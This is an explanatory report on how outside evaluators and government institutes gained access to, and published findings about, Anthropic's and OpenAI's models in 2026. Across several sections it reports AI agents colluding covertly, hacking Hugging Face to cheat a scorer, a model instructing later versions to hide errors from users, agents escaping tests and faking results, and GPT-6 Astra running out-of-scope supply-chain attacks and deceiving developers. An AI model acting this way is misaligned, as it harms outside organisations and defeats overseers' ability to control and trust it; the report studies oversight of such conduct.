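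The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the share of the research that AI did. METR was told that people still led the work and AI mostly assisted them, though staff saw early signs that AI might soon make important contributions on its own.

This distinction affects whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have reached the threshold already.

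METR's central estimates do not quite establish this if the line counts only the speed-up that AI causes. Let *R* be the current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace, and *a* the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − *a*)(*R* − 1), so the speed-up from AI is:

*R* / [1 + (1 − *a*)(*R* − 1)]

With *R* = 2 and *a* = 0.8, the pace without AI would be 1.2 and the speed-up from AI about 1.67. With the same *a*, the speed-up would be about 2.14 for *R* = 3 and about 1.23 for *R* = 1.3, so METR's range includes values on both sides of the line. These results are somewhat too low because the calculation assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period, when it must have given some. If the line refers to the company's total pace, whatever the cause, Anthropic is right on it by METR's central estimate.

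### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its risk report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that the comparison was with how fast the work would have gone without AI.

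METR also read a private version of the report, and its review of the section on automated research came out on the same day as the November assessment. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public version omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company thought it might already have crossed it.

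METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed about how to describe the speed-up, but very little about its size. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

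Anthropic's public sentence may still have been accurate, since the central estimate was just below two and the company had reason to think even that was too high. But readers needed to know how narrow the margin was to judge whether stronger safeguards would soon be due. METR knew this detail was missing only because Anthropic had shown it the private version, and it could publish the comparison only because Anthropic allowed it to.

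The August claim and METR's November estimate are not directly comparable, because the estimate describes October and includes models that Anthropic finished after the August report's cut-off. Three months of further progress may explain part of the difference between "not yet" and "about twice".

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed three earlier Anthropic risk reports before the August one. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic released in October 2025 as practice for possible future duties under its scaling policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and similar models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

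For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of important assumptions and to say whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low but found some of the report's reasoning too confident. It thought, for instance, that the model might reason in a misaligned way without writing any of it down.

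Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR examined how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing details affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR judged them reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of some missing information about how much the models had changed between generations.

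The pilot review influenced the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, although METR had also added new ones. Readers benefit when a reviewer gets errors corrected before publication, but they then see a cleaner report than the one the reviewer first received. METR published these counts, so readers could tell that this had happened.

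In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had an unredacted copy and commented on the five redactions in the public text. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February version and the version it received on 3 March. According to its list of publications, METR reported later that month that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

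METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR thought that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

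The May review is useful evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic decides how much METR can see, but METR still disclosed an embarrassing error and called the company's evidence inadequate. METR accepted Anthropic's verdict but not the support for it, so someone who had read only that the two agreed would have missed most of the review.

METR's access has grown since the pilot, from documents about particular models to data on the whole research process, but readers can see a smaller proportion of its evidence. In October 2025, METR thought the small cuts Anthropic made to its own report were justified. A year later, Anthropic made large cuts to METR's report that METR did not endorse.

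### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that could stop progress from speeding up further. The public version still includes METR's conclusion that it had seen no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more data.

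METR could publish its main conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether METR's findings depended on it. METR did this throughout the report and added a table of important evidence that it could or could not discuss. This is better than the undisclosed removals METR accepted in its four-company assessment earlier in the year, because readers at least know which conclusions they cannot check.

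McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that fully explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster rivals would add to the danger that METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

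The safety argument is serious because, if METR is right that faster AI development is dangerous, publicly describing how to achieve it could do real harm. The argument is strongest for training methods that a competitor could copy. It is hard to judge how much of the missing evidence describes such methods, because only Anthropic and METR have seen it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the same details private. It was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever, and its methods are part of what investors would be buying.

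Publishing the evidence could help competitors, which is a reason to withhold it from the public, but it doesn't explain why METR should be the only outsider to see it. A government body or another evaluator could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and state whether it agreed. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress use its legal powers to obtain the report.

METR described Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters especially here because the missing evidence did not point clearly in one direction. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another competent reader could have reached a different estimate from the same material.

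The October terms might have produced a fuller report. UA.News reports that they barred Anthropic from removing evidence about research speed or bottlenecks unless it concerned customers, legal advice or model architecture. But the company and METR could disagree about whether a detail counts as architecture or training methods. The November report can't show how Anthropic will use its narrower rights to remove material, because it came from a project in which those rights were broader.

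### What readers can check

Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and measure how quickly their scores have risen. But Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing, and nobody outside the company can test them. Anthropic supplied their scores, so any scoring mistake it made would probably affect METR's estimate of 1.9. Outsiders could check a model's score if Anthropic later released the model, but the company has no plans to release Model 2.

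Readers have even less evidence about what caused the acceleration, because the public report omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. They can see that staff feel more productive and that the company merges far more code, but both would be true even if most of the acceleration came from hiring or better training methods. They also have to take METR's word that there are no major bottlenecks.

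If anything, METR's dependence on Anthropic for access would have discouraged it from contradicting the company's August report. Its donors may have influenced it in the other direction, toward exaggeration, since some of their recent pledges are for tracking recursive self-improvement, and an alarming result makes that work look more urgent. But Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for evidence to support a view they already held.

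Anthropic's McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this agreement is weaker support than it may appear because he and METR drew on the same internal data. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stood against its scaling policy. That analysis could reveal a mistake in METR's reasoning, but it would not be an independent check on the scores Anthropic gave METR.

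## What terms did OpenAI set for its outside evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, promising them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November gave them less access than he had promised. OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement that summer, when it let METR examine how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

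### The review after the Hugging Face attack

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no valid solution, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

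OpenAI asked METR to investigate the attack, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They received about 1,300 in total, including the agents' raw chains of thought. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run AI models.

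OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the review's scope gave METR no mandate to investigate this.

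METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. METR stands by its findings, but admitted that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction.

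The team could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so it had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. METR found several errors in the agents' work, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data, and could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

METR reviewed the July attack after it happened, so it knew that something had gone wrong and could search the records to find out how. An evaluator working before release has to judge whether something might go wrong, perhaps in a way nobody has seen before. Even a full explanation of the July attack would give little idea of how likely another one is.

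Ordinary pre-release testing would also not have covered the main model involved. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo used the incident to argue that evaluators should work inside companies while models are in training.

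METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results.

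### Three dismissals in October

Early in October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on teams responsible for AI safety and for keeping models aligned with human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings.

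Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In the same post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

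Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang made the broader accusation that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It claimed that its investigation had found misconduct beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and declined to argue about the details in public. Financial Express reproduces the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

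In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives a more specific reason for the firings. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Korbak's and Balesni's accounts match the newspaper's on one point, as all of them involve contact with outside safety organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether the information was confidential, whether the researchers had permission to share it, or whether OpenAI would have fired a less critical employee for doing the same. According to CNBC, Balesni also wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders.

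Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI included METR in its November agreements, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September, both companies had promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes decisions.

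Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of the two people thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators.

The companies worried that embedded evaluators could take their methods to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

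Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its normal practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

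Much of what the sources described could be true even if these replies are accurate. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted to approve entire reports. The terms both companies later announced are consistent with their replies. The sources may have described an opening position that the companies then dropped, but nobody outside the talks can confirm this.

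Reuters also saw a contract that a developer already used with an evaluation firm. It could bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is unknown to the public, so under a broad definition the developer could keep most of the evidence from being published, even without a formal right to approve the report.

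Critics had asked for stronger guarantees. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed September's public letter calling for evaluators to control their findings and for protection from retaliation.

### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four evaluators has a different job:

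- Apollo is to send six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions or controls.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts.
- Transluce is to spend six weeks, from early December, examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
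- Goodfire is to monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers debug them.

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

Apollo's task shows that these assessments can cover more than a finished model. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has already reported one example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling later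 versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

For this work, Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the rewards and available reasoning, and the ability to query model versions from partway through training. A tester with only the final model could see that it behaved badly but would struggle to find out whether training had taught it to.

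OpenAI limits this access to specific claims, models and periods. It may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since it would have to judge material it hasn't seen, but it can tell readers which questions it couldn't assess.

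Transluce published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought and many transcripts. It can ask for more, and it plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

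Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work there, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle a company's secrets. But OpenAI could also use them to keep out an experienced critic, and it would need to give little explanation beyond a security concern.

The protocol also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods commonly prevent people who have seen one company's secrets from moving straight to work that would benefit a competitor. They can also make a tester less eager to please a possible future employer. But they are hard on small organisations. METR, for example, works with several developers and would have trouble replacing people who had to stay away from a rival's models for long.

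If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so managers can't keep an embarrassing finding from the people who oversee them. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the public has to trust it to act on what it reads.

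### Approved contacts and formal attestation

Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest people for approval. If any other OpenAI employee contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

The approved list could protect employees as well as OpenAI. After the October dismissals, a researcher on the list might feel safer answering questions than one who had to guess what was allowed. But an employee who wants to report a problem that a manager has ignored may say nothing if the company would know about the conversation.

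Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms come from Apollo's public summary, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the system's logs and publish the finding if they showed the gap. If the logs were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If the engineer instead says that a manager told the team not to investigate a warning, there may be no record of the conversation. OpenAI could then keep the claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

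Attestation has a legitimate purpose. An employee may misremember or know only part of what happened, while a formal statement is a claim the company can later be held to. METR relied on such a statement in August, when OpenAI attested that the transcripts it had supplied were unredacted. A careless remark is also riskier for OpenAI than it was in the summer, because California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The rule most restricts information about people's decisions, which evaluators often can't confirm from a model or its logs.

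### What Apollo and Transluce can publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on its other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

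Transluce has editorial control over its report too, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal prototype drove the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model during its six weeks, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. OpenAI might reasonably worry that these results would reveal its plans to competitors, but it could have required a delay or redactions instead of excluding every result.

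### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because Transluce had a reason to describe its new arrangement generously.

In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally get access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment with METR would be less extensive than that proposal, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run and the agreed limits.

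Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators use such conversations to discover what they have failed to ask about, including records they might otherwise never learn exist.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

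Her description may well be accurate, since few outsiders have ever seen training records or unreleased models at a frontier developer. But deep access to selected material is different from the access that Altman described. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference, because a month earlier Anthropic had given METR access close to an employee's without any standards. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so it could still keep its pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he is concerned that its announcement didn't mention the pledge.

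A narrower scope can help, because six people with a specific question and the right training records might learn more than they would by searching a whole company's documents. This works only if the question is well chosen, and OpenAI has to agree to it.

The two companies' terms are hard to rank overall. Anthropic offered METR wider access and narrower redactions, but requires new evaluators to get its approval before publishing. OpenAI has let Apollo and Transluce decide their own published conclusions from the start, but it controls more of what they can see. The table compares what the companies and evaluators announced, and adds what Anthropic told Reuters about new evaluators.

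| Term | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | METR at the highest level of access; SecureBio at the lowest |
| Size and length | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks | METR: six people |
| Internal systems | Selected models and records, agreed for each assessment | METR: roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use |
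| Contact with employees | Apollo: people whom OpenAI approves; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | METR: Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Approval before publication | OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full reports; Apollo needs attestation or its own proof for what employees say | METR does not need approval; new evaluators do |
| Redactions | Apollo: confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information | METR: narrowly defined categories only |
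| Public comment on redactions | Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions | METR can object without revealing the redacted information |
| Specific exclusions | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | METR faces limits on customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Payment | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds |

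## Are government institutes more independent than private evaluators?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with public money, so they don't need developers' fees and are financially more independent than an evaluator such as Apollo. But they need developers' permission to test, as private evaluators do, and they belong to governments with their own plans for AI. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first, and AISI had no legal means to object.

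### Funding and legal powers

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Bloomberg story *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, carried by Business Standard, calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

The UK institute cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee access before release or action when public and company safety assessments differ. The government once promised to give the institute a basis in law, but only to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee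 report*. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

A House of Commons select committee wants a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release, with AISI supplying technical evidence (summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Keeping the two bodies separate might preserve some of AISI's present advantages, since developers may be more open with a body that can't punish them.

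CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, is also publicly funded. In August 2024, then called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. In February 2025 it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which would run them for any developer that wanted them. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. This arrangement spares the government the cost of building testing facilities, but Scale's training-data business reintroduces a commercial conflict of interest that public funding had avoided.

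A presidential order of June 2026 added a preview that lets the US government see the most capable models before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts the order's word "voluntary" in quotation marks, perhaps because the government soon showed it could apply pressure in other ways. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials that one of its researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic then restricted access for all users, including Americans. About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5.

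The US government can therefore block a model, but CAISI can't. In this case officials acted on a company's tip after the release, using rules written for goods and software that cross borders. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls export controls a blunt tool and the government's authority to use them on AI models unsettled. Neither institute has compulsory powers like the EU's.

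### What public money changes

AISI doesn't bill OpenAI for its tests, so it can't lose a fee or the next contract over a damaging report. Its staff get a public salary, not shares in the company they are testing. Public funding largely removes these pressures, which did the most to distort audits in Gujarat.

AISI also has a way to limit subtler forms of leniency. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that AISI designs and approves its experiments, and drafts its report, before it receives a model. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder to change a method after seeing an awkward result. A private evaluator could do the same, so the benefit doesn't depend on who funds the evaluator.

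A publicly funded institute still depends on developers for access to their models. AISI wants a helpful-only version of each model, control over the filters, the ability to train the model further and regular talks with the developer's own testers. It estimated that its most thorough tests would take several weeks. Developers decide whether it gets this access and time, and AISI could not finish all its tests of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI could test leading models because of its "trusted relationships" with developers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A private evaluator that has to keep a developer's goodwill is in much the same position.

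Public institutes also hire from the same small pool of experts. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined AISI to lead its research. People can move the other way too. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how they had assessed the conflict of interest when Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The case shows that a public post doesn't rule out a financial tie to a developer, but it isn't evidence of bias in AISI's tests, because ARIA is a separate body.

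Governments also want their AI industries to grow. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI capabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That money is for British firms and hardware, while the best-known models AISI tests are American, so ministers have little direct stake in OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales. Ministers have more to lose if a developer stops cooperating. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promoted AISI at the United Nations in September as a leader in AI safety, and it can't lead without access to the newest models. CAISI's position is more awkward, because it tests companies that its own government wants to succeed.

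In principle, a public body answers to elected politicians. But the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

### Why didn't AISI get Claude Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved US organisations, because the model does sensitive hacking and biology work that the public version blocks. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had withheld a major model from AISI before. That may be too strong, since Computer Weekly wrote in 2024 that MPs were concerned by reports that the institute could not get some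 models. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that this was the first time it had happened with an Anthropic model.

Anthropic didn't explain why it left out AISI, a government tester. At the launch, it had said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for the exclusion, but nobody had confirmed this.

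Their suspicion looked more plausible on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days earlier. A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

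The policy is probably the best explanation for the Mythos 5.1 refusal, but it doesn't fit all the facts. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in the same week as Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra sooner, or they may have applied the policy unevenly.

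Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. In August it had paused some outside hacking tests after its models took unauthorised actions against real organisations, including during AISI's live-internet runs. AISI published a report on those runs weeks before the refusal. No source claims that Anthropic was retaliating, and the company had disclosed similar incidents itself.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Such caution is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because each organisation that receives it could misuse it or let it leak. But if a developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI cannot report weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them before launch. Anthropic had previously changed its defences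 in response to AISI's findings. AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but only with its filters on, unless Anthropic agreed to turn them off.

For Mythos 5.1, a tester's nationality mattered more than its source of funding. AISI's public budget protected it from customer pressure, but not from a foreign government's request to companies under its own jurisdiction.

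AISI's loss of access was temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and confirmed that AISI had tested an earlier version before the launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### The GPT-6 Astra findings

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's hacking classifiers switched off. It gave Astra a security exercise in a simulated environment to see whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

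Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it sometimes treated the reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

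These results describe the model more than the product, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of behaviour. An ordinary customer should therefore see less of it. AISI's caution that Astra may have recognised a simulation also applies here. But the results are a serious warning for anyone who runs the model without the classifiers, including OpenAI.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI published these findings on 28 September. AISI says it aims to report to developers before they release a model, so OpenAI probably knew the main results when it decided to release Astra, though neither organisation has published what AISI told OpenAI or when. If so, the test worked as a pre-release check only for OpenAI, which could adjust its safeguards or delay the release. For the first 25 days, customers deciding whether to give Astra access to their systems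 had to rely on OpenAI's own system card.

Such a delay can have ordinary causes. Testers need time to read transcripts and check their results, and it may be safer to let a developer fix a weakness before describing it in public. A late report can still help customers, who can isolate the model or monitor it more closely, but it comes too late for the public to question the release decision. AISI had no power to postpone the release until its report was ready.

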